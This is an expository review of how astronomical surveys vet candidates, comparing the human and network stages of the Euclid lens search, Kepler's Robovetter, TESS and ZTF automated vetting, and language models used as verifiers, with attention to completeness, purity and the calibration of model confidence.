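Each object started the first volunteer stage with a score of 0.0005 and went on to volunteer grading only if its score rose above 0.01. One "lens" answer from the skilled volunteer in the earlier example would not have been enough, but two would. The 2025 search lowered the cut to 0.00001, below the starting score, so an object passed unless volunteers voted it down.

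An object could skip the grading stage only if its score was within about 1.3 billionths of 1. In earlier searches, only 50% to 85% of objects with such scores were grade A or B, so these scores are not probabilities.

In the grading stage, up to ten volunteers graded each object from A to X. The experts saw only the objects with more than an 87% chance of being an A or B, according to the volunteers' combined answers.

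Each stage of human inspection misses a few bright lenses, so the shortcuts to the experts reduce the chance of losing the clearest ones. Of the roughly 5,000 grade A lenses that the three routes found, about 4,000 came directly from the networks.

The table counts only candidates that met the thresholds in the main area. Experts graded about 25,000 objects during the main search, including some from the areas searched earlier. The whole project produced 6,073 grade A and 8,999 grade B candidates, 15,072 in all, along with 9,010 possible lenses (grade C) and 2,580 non-lenses.

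| | 2025 search | 2026 search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Area (square degrees) | 63 | 2,000 |
| Objects scored by networks | 1.09 million | 68 million |
| Objects shown to volunteers | 115,000 | 300,000 |
| Objects graded by experts | 7,362 | 26,662 |
| Share of objects that experts saw | 0.68% | 0.04% |
| Grade A and B lenses | 497 | 15,072 |
| Expert inspections per lens | 14.8 | 1.8 |

Expert time was about eight times as productive in 2026. Better networks, the new grading stage and stricter selection all contributed to the gain. Under the stricter selection, experts saw a much smaller share of the objects, mostly the clearest ones. Selecting from a larger pool also makes a network look better in comparisons. According to Lines and colleagues, experts found no clear non-lenses among the 1,000 highest-scoring objects from either of two top networks, but those objects were chosen from 68 million,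 whereas Zoobot's 2025 list was the top 1,000 of about one million.

The 2026 search still found more lenses than expected. Forecasts made with the 2025 networks ranged from 3,900 to 7,600 lenses, with the upper figure based on volunteers inspecting a million objects and experts inspecting 15,000. The search found about twice as many lenses as the upper forecast, using less than a third of the volunteer inspections but nearly twice as many expert ones.

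### What one more inspection would find

A team can judge how well it spent its budget by comparing the yield of the last candidates it inspected with the yield of the first ones it left out. In a search for gravitational lenses, the yield is the number of lenses divided by the number of candidates. Experts graded random samples of the candidates that volunteers had rejected, so Holloway and colleagues could estimate how many lenses each stage lost.

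| Candidates in the main area | Number | Grade A or B lenses | Lenses per 100 inspections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sent to experts by networks | 8,500 | 6,300 | 74 |
| Sent after first volunteer stage | 2,500 | 1,600 | 64 |
| Sent after volunteer grading | 4,900 | 2,700 | 55 |
| Rejected after volunteer grading | 22,000 | 7,000 | 32 |
| Rejected at first volunteer stage | 105,000 | 7,100 | 7 |
| Rejected by networks | 60 million | 5,300 | 0.009 |

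The estimate for the networks is based on a single lens, so the true number could be anywhere from about 400 to 22,000.

The direct route from networks to experts had a purity of 74%, slightly below what an 80% cut should give. Overlap between the networks' lists is a likely reason. Suppose two lists of 100 objects each contain 85 lenses, with 70 lenses in common but no shared mistakes. The merged list has 100 lenses and 30 other objects, so its purity is 77%.

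The direct route alone would have found an estimated 21% of the grade A and B lenses in the main area. The volunteer stages added 4,300 lenses, but required four million volunteer answers and 7,400 more expert inspections.

The cut after volunteer grading lost the most lenses. About two-thirds of the candidates it rejected came from the higher-scoring group, which was sampled more heavily. Of the sample from that group, 47% were grade A or B, not far below the 55% among candidates that passed. Holloway and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' limited time determined this threshold. With 14,000 more inspections, the experts could have found more than 6,000 additional lenses. At ten grades per candidate, each of those lenses would have taken about 21 expert grades, compared with 18 for each lens among the candidates that passed.

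The number of grades needed to find each lens rises quickly further down the list. Finding one would take about 150 grades among the objects rejected at the first volunteer stage and more than 100,000 among those the networks rejected.

Promising-first review made the catalogue purer but less complete. At these yields, the experts would have found almost 4,000 more lenses if the team had accepted the networks' 8,500 best candidates without inspection and used the time on the higher-scoring candidates that volunteer grading rejected. Completeness for grades A and B would have risen from about a third to a little under half. But the catalogue would also have contained about 2,200 entries that experts would have graded C or X, and its purity measured against expert grades would have been about 87%.

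Many users would accept that exchange for a population study if they knew the purity. Someone choosing individual lenses to observe with a telescope might prefer the smaller, graded list. In a more cautious version, experts would skip only the very top of the networks' lists, where they found no clear non-lenses. That would free 1,000 to 2,000 inspections, enough to find perhaps 500 to 900 more lenses, with almost no loss of purity.

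### How losses multiply

Holloway and colleagues estimate that the main search found 73% of the grade A lenses (likely range 58% to 81%) that experts would have found by grading all 68 million objects, and 34% of the grade A and B lenses together (28% to 39%). By the same measure, Lines and colleagues give 81% and 43% for the full 2,000 square degrees, which include the 250 square degrees searched earlier for training and calibration. Experts graded about 62 candidates per square degree in the calibration field, while the three routes sent them about nine per square degree in the main area.

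Completeness falls quickly when objects must pass several stages. If each of three stages keeps 80% of the lenses that reach it, only 51% pass all three. Holloway and colleagues tested the two volunteer stages by applying the 2026 thresholds to lenses from three earlier searches.

| Lenses first found in | Sent straight to experts | Sent to volunteer grading | Share of those that passed grading | Total reaching experts |
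|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 search | 37% | 55% | 50% | 64% |
| 200-square-degree search | 22% | 65% | 39% | 48% |
| Calibration field | 26% | 72% | 25% | 44% |

The first volunteer stage passed 87% to 98% of these lenses to the experts or to volunteer grading. Volunteers then rejected at least half of the lenses they graded. The test did not include the networks' direct route, which would have recovered many of the clearest lenses.

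Multiplying average rates is accurate if every lens has the same chance of passing each stage, but faint lenses tend to fail at every stage. Suppose half the lenses are bright and half are faint, and each stage keeps 95% of the bright ones and 45% of the faint ones. The average rate is 70%, and multiplying it over three stages gives a completeness of 34%. The actual completeness is 47%, because 86% of the bright lenses and 9% of the faint ones survive all three stages, so nine out of ten lenses in the catalogue are bright.

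Simulated lenses in the Euclid search show the same pattern. When the signal from the arc was less than about ten times the noise, a lens usually had less than a 20% chance of passing both volunteer stages and receiving an A or B grade from the experts. At a given brightness, lenses with wider arcs were more likely to get through. A population study that ignored this would underestimate how common faint, compact lenses are.

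Lenses that astronomers had already reported provide a separate check on the search. A re-examination of these in Euclid images left 549 galaxy-scale lenses in the search area. The search had found 428 of them (78%), including 96% of those graded "sure" and 56% of those graded "possible". Volunteers rejected 66 of the missed lenses, and the networks rejected 44. Lines and colleagues treat the 96% as an upper limit because most of the previously reported lenses came from ground-based images and are therefore unusually bright and wide.

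In a study of volunteer grading, Holloway and colleagues made a more optimistic forecast. Using candidates from the 2025 search, they estimated that volunteers could produce a list containing 79% of grade A and B lenses at 41% purity, before any expert saw it. They expected this to yield 12,500 true lenses from the 2026 data. That forecast implies about 16,000 lenses in total, whereas the completeness estimate for the full area implies about 35,000. The 79% was relative to lenses the 2025 search had found, so it left out any the search had missed.

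### The load for the whole survey

Euclid will eventually cover 14,000 square degrees, seven times the area of the 2026 search. Holloway and colleagues project how many candidates the networks would send directly to experts if the networks' performance stayed the same.

| Area (square degrees) | Candidates sent directly | Grade A or B lenses among them |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7,500 (second data release) | 35,000 | 25,000 |
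| 14,000 (whole survey) | 65,000 | 48,000 |

This route finds only about a fifth of the lenses. Adding the others would probably push the number of candidates for the whole survey beyond 200,000, unless the earlier stages become almost perfectly pure. At ten grades per candidate, 200,000 candidates would need two million grades. That is about 30,000 for each of the 67 experts who took part in the 2026 search, where they averaged about 4,000 each.

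Using fewer graders per candidate would save time, and the team already did this when the first few experts agreed that an object was a clear lens or non-lens. There is less time to save on intermediate candidates, because experts disagree about them most.

Software that reconstructs the lens and the distant galaxy behind it could also do some of the experts' work. In the 2025 search, it modelled 374 candidates well, and 59 of those then looked unlikely to be lenses. However, at least four experts had to check each model in the 2026 search, so modelling all 15,072 candidates would require at least 60,000 more judgements.

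Better networks and volunteers cannot solve the problem by themselves. Experts graded 26,662 objects in 2026. Even if all of these had been grade A or B lenses, they would have covered only about three-quarters of the estimated 35,000 lenses. Lines and colleagues therefore expect that later searches will have to automate the final grading as well.

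## Catalogues made without human review

Euclid's shortage of experts is one reason to automate the final decision. Thompson and colleagues automated it for the Kepler planet search's last catalogue because they wanted to measure how often the vetting went wrong, and to do that they had to vet real and simulated signals in exactly the same way.

### The argument from uniformity

The case for removing people rests on three premises.

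1. Population statistics need a catalogue with known error rates.
2. A team can measure those rates only for a procedure it can rerun on signals whose true nature it knows.
3. People cannot vet the huge number of test signals this requires, or judge them consistently.

If all three hold, software has to make every decision in a catalogue meant for population statistics. Each is open to objection.

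Some catalogue users do not need known error rates. An astronomer deciding whether to spend a night observing one planet wants the best available judgement of that planet. Knowing that the software treated every other signal the same way does not help with that decision.

A team can sometimes measure its errors without a rerun. The Euclid team had experts grade random samples of the rejected objects to estimate how many lenses it had missed. But this works only if experts can recognise a real object by looking at it. Most of Kepler's planets are too small, and their stars too faint, for astronomers to confirm them by measuring the star's motion. Experts grading a sample of rejected Kepler signals would therefore often give opinions that can't be confirmed. For the faintest signals, a team can be sure of the answer mainly when it has made the signal itself.

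The third premise is about the time that testing takes. Teams already test people this way, as Space Warps does by mixing simulated lenses into its volunteers' queue. Kepler's vetting software was tested on about 74,000 signals. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 620 hours to go through them, which a large team could manage once. But the Kepler team changed its thresholds repeatedly, and each change required another pass. The software needed only a few minutes per pass after its input measurements were computed, though some of those took weeks. People are also less consistent. The lens experts repeated only 73% of their own answers.

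### How the Robovetter decides

Kepler's vetting program, the Robovetter, is a set of rules written by astronomers. It examined 32,534 signals that the search software had found in four years of data. It applied four main tests to each signal.

- Does the signal look unlike a transit, for example because it follows a smooth wave or comes almost entirely from one deep dip?
- Are there signs of a pair of eclipsing stars, such as a second dip or dips that alternate in depth?
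- Does the dimming come from a neighbouring star?
- Does the signal match the period and timing of another object whose light may have contaminated the measurement?

A single "yes" is normally enough for rejection. The program accepted 4,034 signals, which Kepler calls planet candidates.

The Robovetter rejected Kepler-62f, an already confirmed planet that orbits where liquid water might exist on its surface, because it had only two good transits and the rules require three. The planet crossed its star four times during the observations. One transit fell at the edge of a gap in the data and narrowly failed a test for missing measurements. Another failed a test for events that occur on many stars at once, which suggest a fault in the instrument. Thompson and colleagues included the planet in a separate table of potentially habitable planets but did not change its classification. They advise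 using only the uniform sample for population studies.

The Robovetter also scores each signal by repeating its decision 10,000 times with small random changes to most of the measurements. The score is the share of runs in which the signal passes, not the probability that the signal is a planet. An accepted signal with a low score only just passed.

People still influenced the catalogue. They wrote the tests and adjusted the thresholds by hand, partly by checking the results against known planets and known false positives. They also manually removed a few duplicate signals from the real data, but not from the simulated data. They gave up only the option of changing an individual signal's classification because it looked wrong.

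### Measuring the Robovetter's mistakes

To measure completeness, the team ran an injection test, which passes artificial signals of known type through the pipeline. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team added one simulated planet to the images of each of 146,295 stars and ran the search again. The search found 45,281 of these planets. The team had deliberately made many of the others too weak to detect. The Robovetter then accepted 85.2% of the 45,281.

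Measuring purity required signals that were certain to be false but resembled Kepler's real noise. The team made them in two ways.

- Inversion turns the record of a star's brightness upside down. Transits become brief brightenings, which the search ignores, but noise that swings up and down about equally still produces dips.
- Scrambling puts the fourth year of data first, followed by the third, second and first. A planet's transits are no longer evenly spaced, but faults that recur at the same time each year still line up.

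After removing signals from stars with known planets or eclipses, the team had 28,735 false alarms. The Robovetter accepted 119 of them, or 0.4%. If *f* is the share of false alarms it accepts, the purity of the real catalogue is

purity = 1 − (signals rejected ÷ signals accepted) × (*f* ÷ (1 − *f*))

As in the earlier sections, a low *f* does not guarantee high purity. Among faint signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around stars roughly like the Sun, the Robovetter accepted 1.1% of the false alarms. The published purity implies that it rejected about 45 signals from the actual search for each one it accepted, or about 4,500 for every 100. At that ratio, accepting 1.1% of false alarms means that about 50 of every 100 accepted signals were noise.

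| Signals | Completeness of vetting | Purity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Periods under 100 days, all stars | above 85% | above 98% |
| Faint, 200 to 500 days, roughly Sun-like stars | 76.7% | 50.5% |

The purity figures count only false entries caused by noise, and the completeness figures leave out planets that the search never found.

The 50.5% is also uncertain because it depends on how closely the artificial false alarms resemble real ones. Thompson and colleagues tested this on faint long-period signals around all types of star. Their combined estimate of purity was 37%, but inverted data alone gave 24% and scrambled data alone gave 51%. Inversion reproduces a common image fault that recurs about once a year and is hard to reject, while scrambling produces too few signals of that kind. The share of false alarms accepted differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the two tests, but the estimated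 purity doubled.

That sensitivity is the best support for the third premise. Reviewers would have to vet about 5,000 false alarms from this one group of signals to measure a false acceptance rate of 1.2% to within 0.3 percentage points. However, the Kepler team used the same simulated signals to help choose its thresholds and to measure the results, so the reported error rates may be slightly too low.

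Because purity and completeness are known, users can choose a different balance between them. Among faint long-period signals, keeping only those that score above 0.6 raises purity to 85%, while completeness stays above 50%. The estimated number of planets hardly changes after correction for both rates.

Applying the same automated rules to every signal produces some obvious mistakes. The Robovetter rejected 44 of 2,279 confirmed planets in the catalogue, and a careful look at the data shows that most of these rejections were wrong. Kepler-10b, a rocky planet that orbits its star in less than a day, failed a test of transit shape because an earlier processing step had distorted its transits. The same test accounted for 12 of the 44 rejections. The team had set the test's threshold to keep noise out of the long-period entries, but all 12 planets have periods under 50 days.

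### What people found among the rejected signals

In *Rescuing Unrecognized Exoplanet Candidates in Kepler Data*, Bryson, Flynn and colleagues (2021) checked whether people could find planets the Robovetter had missed. Other researchers had already reviewed some of the rejected signals, leaving 25,978 that nobody had examined individually. The team chose 306 borderline cases from three overlapping groups.

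| Why the signal was borderline | Signals | Passed human vetting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robovetter score between 0.05 and 0.1 | 31 | 3 |
| Accepted under more lenient thresholds | 58 | 0 |
| Accepted under thresholds tuned to recover possible planets | 270 | 3 |

The vetters checked whether each signal looked like a transit and came from the right star, then examined the best ones more closely. Six passed, of which five are plausible planets and one is a companion star. One of the five may be a second planet in a system where Kepler had found only one. Bryson and colleagues claim only that the five are as likely to be real as similar entries in the catalogue.

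The team also tested its vetters, and the test shows why human error rates are hard to measure. The vetters saw 31 simulated signals, stripped of anything that would reveal their origin, and rated seven as good. Five of the seven (71%) were injected planets and two were false alarms. Bryson and colleagues report 83%, apparently leaving out a false alarm caused by a star whose flares looked like transits when inverted. With only seven cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The test also covered only the first stage of vetting, because the closer examination would have revealed where the signals came from.

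Five planets would add about 0.1% to the catalogue. However, two of them have periods of 215 and 325 days, a range with few entries, so they could matter more there.

Adding planets that the Robovetter rejected but people accepted would also make the measured completeness wrong. Suppose the Robovetter accepts 77% of injected planets of some kind and 30 real ones. Ignoring false entries, the true number is 30 ÷ 0.77, or about 39. If people then accept three more real planets, dividing 33 by 0.77 gives 43, which is too high because the original correction already included those three. To fix this, people would have to examine the borderline injected planets as well. If they accepted another eight out of every 100 injected planets, completeness would be 85%, and 33 ÷ 0.85 again gives about 39. They would also have to vet borderline false alarms to find out how many of those they would accept.

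Bryson and colleagues avoided the problem by publishing their finds separately. The uniform catalogue is still usable for statistics, and anyone looking for individual planets can consult both lists.

The Robovetter's score would be a poor way to choose which rejected signals to review. In earlier work, Bryson's group changed the thresholds and gained 97 new entries that experts had already examined. The experts had judged 37 of them possible planets, and 24 of those 37 had a score of zero. A team that reviewed only rejected signals with scores above zero would have missed nearly two-thirds of the possible planets.

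### Automated vetting for TESS

People still do much of the vetting for TESS, Kepler's successor, which limits how much of its data astronomers can use. One of the main TESS pipelines produces brightness records for about 20 million stars, but its team vets signals from only the brightest 1.5 million or so, because fainter stars would yield more candidates than people could review. *LEO-Vetter* (Kunimoto, Bryson and colleagues, 2025) describes a program modelled on the Robovetter that could remove this limit.

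Kunimoto and colleagues tried the program on about 200,000 small, cool stars. The search found 18,424 signals. Tests of the brightness records reduced these to 325, and a check of which star had dimmed left 172. The program accepted 91% of the injected planets that the search had found, and only 14 of 15,655 artificial false alarms passed its noise tests. The estimated purity against noise was 97%. The team made the false alarms by scrambling the brightness records, not by inverting them, because the worst noise in TESS data is stray light from the Earth and Moon, which does not produce realistic false alarms when inverted.

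The 91% applies to the 325 signals, not the final 172, because the team simulated planets in the brightness records but not in the images used for the last check. It is also an average over data recorded at very different intervals. Completeness was 70% for stars observed only in the first part of the mission, when TESS recorded these images every 30 minutes, and 89% for those observed only in the latest part, when it recorded them every 200 seconds. Three confirmed planets failed the tests but passed when the team used data taken every two minutes. A population study would need separate completeness figures for each kind of data.

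Liu takes an opposing view in a review of transit searches, describing AI mainly as a way to screen and rank candidates so that people have fewer to examine. Liu argues that the final decision on whether a candidate is a planet still requires physical models, statistical checks and often new observations. A program that uses only a star's brightness cannot rule out every false positive, however consistent its classifications are.

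Kunimoto and colleagues kept all 172 signals in their uniform catalogue, with estimates of how likely each was to be false. They then reviewed the 45 that were not on the official TESS list. None was obviously noise, but seven seemed to come from the wrong star. Of the other 38, the team picked out 21 as promising and judged the rest too weak to trust or probably pairs of stars. Fewer than half of the new entries therefore seemed worth pursuing individually, even though the catalogue was 97% pure against noise. Human review was useful for choosing targets, and it did no harm to the statistics because it did not change the catalogue.

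### The argument from speed

Exploding stars fade, so astronomers also automate vetting to save time. In the Bright Transient Survey, astronomers use ZTF images to find supernovae and similar events in other galaxies, and try to take a spectrum of every one that becomes bright enough. Simple filters left about 50 new candidates a night, of which about seven were the bright events they were looking for. Astronomers looked through these candidates every day for around five years.

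Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. III. BTSbot*, trained a neural network called BTSbot to identify bright events in place of people. It scores each detection using images and 25 measurements, and can request a spectrum by itself. It found every bright event in the test data, on average about an hour sooner than people did. In October 2023, it selected 296 objects in real time. About 93% were real events in other galaxies, and the remaining 20 or so were not.

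SN 2023tyk was the first supernova to go from detection to a published classification without any human action. BTSbot selected it, a robotic instrument took its spectrum, and another program classified it and reported the result.

BTSbot's perfect score on test data shows that it can find the bright events that people find, but not whether it would find events that they overlook. People had picked out every bright event in the training and test data, and many of the negative examples were objects that people had passed over.

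ZTF has since automated more of the work. FLARE now posts its clearer classifications to Fritz, where astronomers still review objects.

The team that discovered AT 2026hnt in Rubin's February 2026 alerts had people involved in the decision to request a spectrum, and still requested one within 21 minutes of the alert. Full automation could therefore have saved at most 21 minutes. BTSbot saved more time, an hour on average, probably because the people it replaced were not always watching. Few teams could keep people on watch throughout Rubin's ten-year survey.

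A wrong choice is also worse on some telescopes than on others. The Bright Transient Survey mostly uses robotic instruments, while the Rubin team was requesting time on the much larger Gemini telescopes. If a review takes 30 seconds and a wasted spectrum is as bad as losing five minutes of a person's time, the earlier rule for weighing errors against review time would have software act alone when it is at least 90% sure. If a wasted spectrum is as bad as losing an hour, the software should be more than 99% sure. BTSbot's selections, 93% of which were real events, would on average meet the 90% standard but not the 99% one.

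## Language models as verifiers of candidates

A team needs thousands of labelled objects or a carefully written set of rules to build a program like BTSbot or the Robovetter. A vision-language model, trained on large collections of text and images, can do the same task from instructions in ordinary language. An astronomer describes what a real candidate looks like and supplies an image, and the model returns a classification with written reasons.

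A large language model is most practical as a verifier between a fast classifier and the experts, where it checks the candidates the classifier has picked out. Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, report that an ordinary image classifier needs milliseconds per image, while a large language model needs several seconds. At three seconds each, the seven million alerts expected from Rubin each night would take about 5,800 hours to process. They suggest that a fast classifier could screen every alert and pass only the interesting or ambiguous ones to the language model.

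Those alerts would be harder to classify than average, so the team needs to know when the model's answer is uncertain enough to send to a person. An ordinary classifier gives each class a number that the team can calibrate, but a language model writes text, so the team has to measure uncertainty another way.

### Three measures of doubt

Stated confidence is a word or number that the model writes next to its verdict, such as "high" or 4 out of 5. To calibrate it, a team checks how often the verdicts at each level are correct on labelled candidates. If the model marks nearly everything "high", the other levels have too few cases to measure, and the team can't use these ratings to choose which cases to review.

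Repeated-run agreement is the share of runs that give the same verdict when the team asks a model the same question several times. The answers can differ because the model's word choice is partly random. Agreement measures how stable a verdict is, much as an ensemble does, so a model that makes the same mistake every time has perfect agreement. Eight "real" verdicts in ten runs therefore don't mean an 80% chance that the candidate is real. To estimate that chance, the team has to run the model ten times on each of a set of labelled candidates, then calculate the share that are real for each number of "real" verdicts from 0 to 10.

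In self-review, a second pass grades or revises the first answer. The grade can be calibrated in the same way as stated confidence. If the second pass can change the verdict, the team needs to count how many wrong verdicts it corrects and how many correct ones it makes wrong. If the same model does both passes, it may repeat its mistake.

### Fifteen examples for each telescope

Stoppa and colleagues tested how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) could separate real changes in the sky from image artefacts in alerts from three surveys. For each survey, the model received written instructions and 15 examples, each with a new image, an older reference image, the difference between them and an astronomer's explanation.

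| Survey | Completeness | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pan-STARRS | 93.1% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| MeerLICHT | 98.7% | 87.7% | 93.4% |
| ATLAS | 94.5% | 88.5% | 91.9% |

The average accuracy was 93%. Image classifiers trained on large labelled samples commonly exceed 98%, so language models are attractive mainly for a new telescope that doesn't yet have such a sample.

Purity would be much lower on a raw alert stream, where real objects are far rarer than in the test sets. With the MeerLICHT error rates and one real alert in 100, purity would be about 9%.

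The team then had Gemini grade its own explanations of the MeerLICHT images from 0 (completely made up) to 5 (perfectly coherent). Explanations of wrong classifications tended to get lower grades. Twelve astronomers graded 200 of the explanations on the same scale. Their average grade was above 4, and they also tended to grade explanations of wrong classifications lower.

### What the gain from problem cases shows

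Stoppa and colleagues reviewed the images with low grades, added a few of them to the 15 examples and reran the analysis. Accuracy on MeerLICHT rose from 93.4% to about 96.7%. This halved the number of errors, eliminating about 105 across roughly 3,200 images.

This is stronger evidence that better examples help than that abstention works. Gemini still classified every image in the second run instead of passing the doubtful ones to experts. To test abstention, the team would have to report how many images fell below a given grade and how many of those were misclassified. Suppose the grades had flagged 300 images, including 150 of the roughly 211 errors. If experts had reviewed all 300 and corrected those errors, accuracy with the original examples would have risen to 98.1%.

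The low grades probably helped find useful examples. Going from 12 ordinary examples to 15 had added only about half a percentage point, so a few more of the same kind probably would not have halved the errors. A direct test would be to add the same number of randomly chosen images and compare the results.

The 96.7% figure is probably also somewhat optimistic, because the paper describes rerunning the same analysis and mentions no new test set. A few added images can't by themselves account for 105 corrected errors, but the team chose them after seeing where the model failed on this dataset. Testing the model on new MeerLICHT images, or images from a later season, would show how much of the gain lasts.

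Six months later, the team repeated the MeerLICHT test through the same Gemini 1.5 Pro service, which Google had since updated. With five new sets of 15 examples and none of the problem cases, accuracy averaged 96.2%. The update alone had therefore produced most of the same gain. It would also have made any calibration from the first test out of date, even though the model's name had hardly changed. Stoppa and colleagues advise teams that depend on commercial models to plan for regular retesting.

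The repeat runs also suggest a weakness in using agreement between runs to measure uncertainty. With the same examples, accuracy varied between runs by only about 0.03 percentage points, or one image in 3,200. Individual answers could have changed in ways that cancelled out, but if they were as stable as the overall accuracy, comparing runs would have revealed almost none of the roughly 120 remaining errors.

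### When most candidates look doubtful

In *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?*, Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a model the harder task of judging candidate ultra-faint dwarf galaxies orbiting the Milky Way. These galaxies show up as slight excesses of stars, and most candidates are spurious. A person has to compare several plots to judge each one. More than 1,650 volunteers had already classified the candidates on the Zooniverse website, with 25 votes per candidate. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini much the same written instructions as the volunteers, without any examples.

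The model labelled 12,599 of the 43,677 candidates as dwarf galaxies. It recognised 55 of 57 known dwarf galaxies, though these may be easier to recognise than undiscovered ones. On candidates where more than 85% of volunteers agreed, its purity was 95% and its completeness 89%, measured against the volunteers' verdict.

Using GPT-5-mini as a first filter would cut the experts' queue by 71%, to 12,599 candidates. Reviewing these at 30 seconds each would still take 105 hours. The model's stated confidence does little to help rank them, because it marked only 135 as high confidence. An expert could review those in just over an hour but would still have 12,464 left.

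Tanoglidis and colleagues also ran the model ten times on each of 4,000 randomly chosen candidates. When they grouped the candidates by the volunteers' votes, the model's average share of "dwarf" verdicts rose with the votes. When they grouped them by the model's verdicts, the votes within each group varied widely, and every group included candidates that most volunteers had rejected.

Both results can be true, for the same reason that a complete catalogue can be impure. Suppose 10% of volunteers vote "dwarf" on each of 10,000 candidates, and 90% do so on each of another 100. The model labels 1,000 of the first group and 90 of the second as dwarfs, and gives each candidate the same label in all ten runs. The share of each group it labels "dwarf" matches the volunteers' votes, at 10% and 90%. But on average, only 17% of volunteers voted "dwarf" on the 1,090 candidates that the model labelled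 "dwarf" in all ten runs.

A survey team needs the results grouped by the model's verdicts, because those are all it has for a new candidate. Even if the verdicts in this grouping closely matched the volunteers' votes, they would only predict how volunteers vote. Calibrating the verdicts against real galaxies would require deeper observations, or simulated galaxies like the 2,600 that the Zooniverse project mixed in with its candidates.

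### Models grading their own reasoning

*AstroAlertBench* tests 13 model configurations on 1,500 ZTF alerts, 300 from each of five classes: supernovae, active galaxies, variable stars, asteroids and artefacts. For each alert, the model received three small images and 19 measurements. It had to choose a class, explain the choice and grade its explanation from 0 to 5 on the evidence, the main interpretation and the alternatives. The benchmark defines "honesty" as how well these grades match the model's actual performance.

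Several models ran both with and without extended reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The table shows how accuracy varied with a model's average grade for each alert.

| Model | Accuracy on all alerts | Graded 4 or more | Graded below 4 | Share graded below 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning | 60.6% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 51.1% | 51.9% | 41.5% | 8% |
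| Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 49.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 48.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 43.7% | 44.1% | 27.8% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 36.3% | 36.8% | 27.7% | 6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning had the most informative grades. If a team automated only the alerts graded 4 or more, it would send a third of all alerts to people, and accuracy on the automated ones would be 53.5%, compared with 48.9% across all alerts. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy to 60.6% but made the grades almost uninformative. For this task, the team would do better to use the reasoning version on every alert than to use the non-reasoning version and send low-graded alerts to people. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all its explanations 4 or more, although its accuracy was 41.9%.

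More accurate models generally gave their own output lower grades. Accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower for each additional point in a model's average grade. This pattern may help someone choose between models, but it can't identify the doubtful alerts within a single model's output.

No model recognised more than 8% of the active galaxies, and the four most accurate configurations each labelled 91% to 93% of them as variable stars. Because the models shared this error, accepting the joint verdict of several models would have made the wrong label look certain. AstroAlertBench suggests giving the models light curves as well.

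In a further test, five configurations each got a second try at 35 alerts with low grades. Each model received its first answer but not the correct class.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after retry | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning | 18 | 28 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 13 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 16 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
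| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 10 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 clearly improved on the retry. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed no verdicts but raised its grades by an average of 0.43 points, so a team relying on the new grades would have trusted the same errors more. The test doesn't show that low grades are a good way to pick alerts for a retry, because no model retried high-graded alerts. Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning had been wrong just as often on those alerts and might have improved just as much on them.

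### Astronomers who could answer "don't know"

Five astronomers classified 15 of the AstroAlertBench alerts from the same kind of images and measurements. Unlike the models, they could answer "don't know", and did so in eight of their 75 answers. They were right 23 times, or in 31% of all their answers and 34% of those where they chose a class.

The benchmark's main results compare the 31% with model scores from all 1,500 alerts. A comparison on the same 15 alerts is fairer. Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning got eight right and the best astronomer got seven. Six of the 13 configurations scored above the astronomers' average and seven below it.

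The different rules explain little of the astronomers' low score. If they had guessed at random instead of answering "don't know", they would have gained one or two correct answers, raising their score to about 33%. The small number of alerts matters more, because a single alert separates the best model from the best astronomer, and each of their scores is uncertain by about 13 percentage points. The 75 human answers all concern the same 15 alerts, so they carry less information than 75 answers about different alerts would.

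The comparison shows that these alerts are hard for both people and models to classify from so little information. It can't show that a model would vet candidates better than a working astronomer, who can look up a source's earlier brightness or order a spectrum. It also can't show whether people or models are better at abstaining, because the models never had that option. Testing that would require giving both the option to decline on a few hundred alerts, then comparing their error rates when each classifies the same share of alerts.

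### An agent that zooms in on spectra

Experts inspect a spectrum by looking at its overall shape and then enlarging the regions where telltale lines should appear. Jia and colleagues built Spec-o3, an agent (a model that can call other software while it works), to follow the same steps. It starts with a plot of the whole spectrum and a description of the object to look for, uses software to enlarge particular wavelength ranges, and then answers yes or no.

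Spec-o3 is a retrained version of Qwen2.5-VL, a fairly small open model. GPT-5 drafted sample inspections, and three astronomers corrected and approved about 1,000 of them for the first stage of training. In the second stage, the model classified spectra with known labels and received a reward for each correct verdict.

Jia and colleagues tested it on five rare kinds of star. They chose lookalikes that a weak classifier had scored above 0.8. The F1 scores below are averages over the five kinds.

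| Program | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Spec-o3, larger version | 76.5% |
| Same model trained without the zoom tool | 55.8% |
| GaiaNet, the best specialised classifier | 64.9% |
| OpenAI's o3, with the zoom tool | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL before retraining, with the zoom tool | 28.3% |

Spec-o3 also performed well on spectra from other telescopes. On three of the star types, its F1 was 81.5% on LAMOST spectra, 81.1% on SDSS spectra and 77.4% on spectra from DESI, another large survey. The specialised classifiers' F1 fell from around 70% to between 49% and 57%. A team could therefore use Spec-o3 on a new survey with less retraining, but would still need labelled spectra from that survey to measure the error rate.

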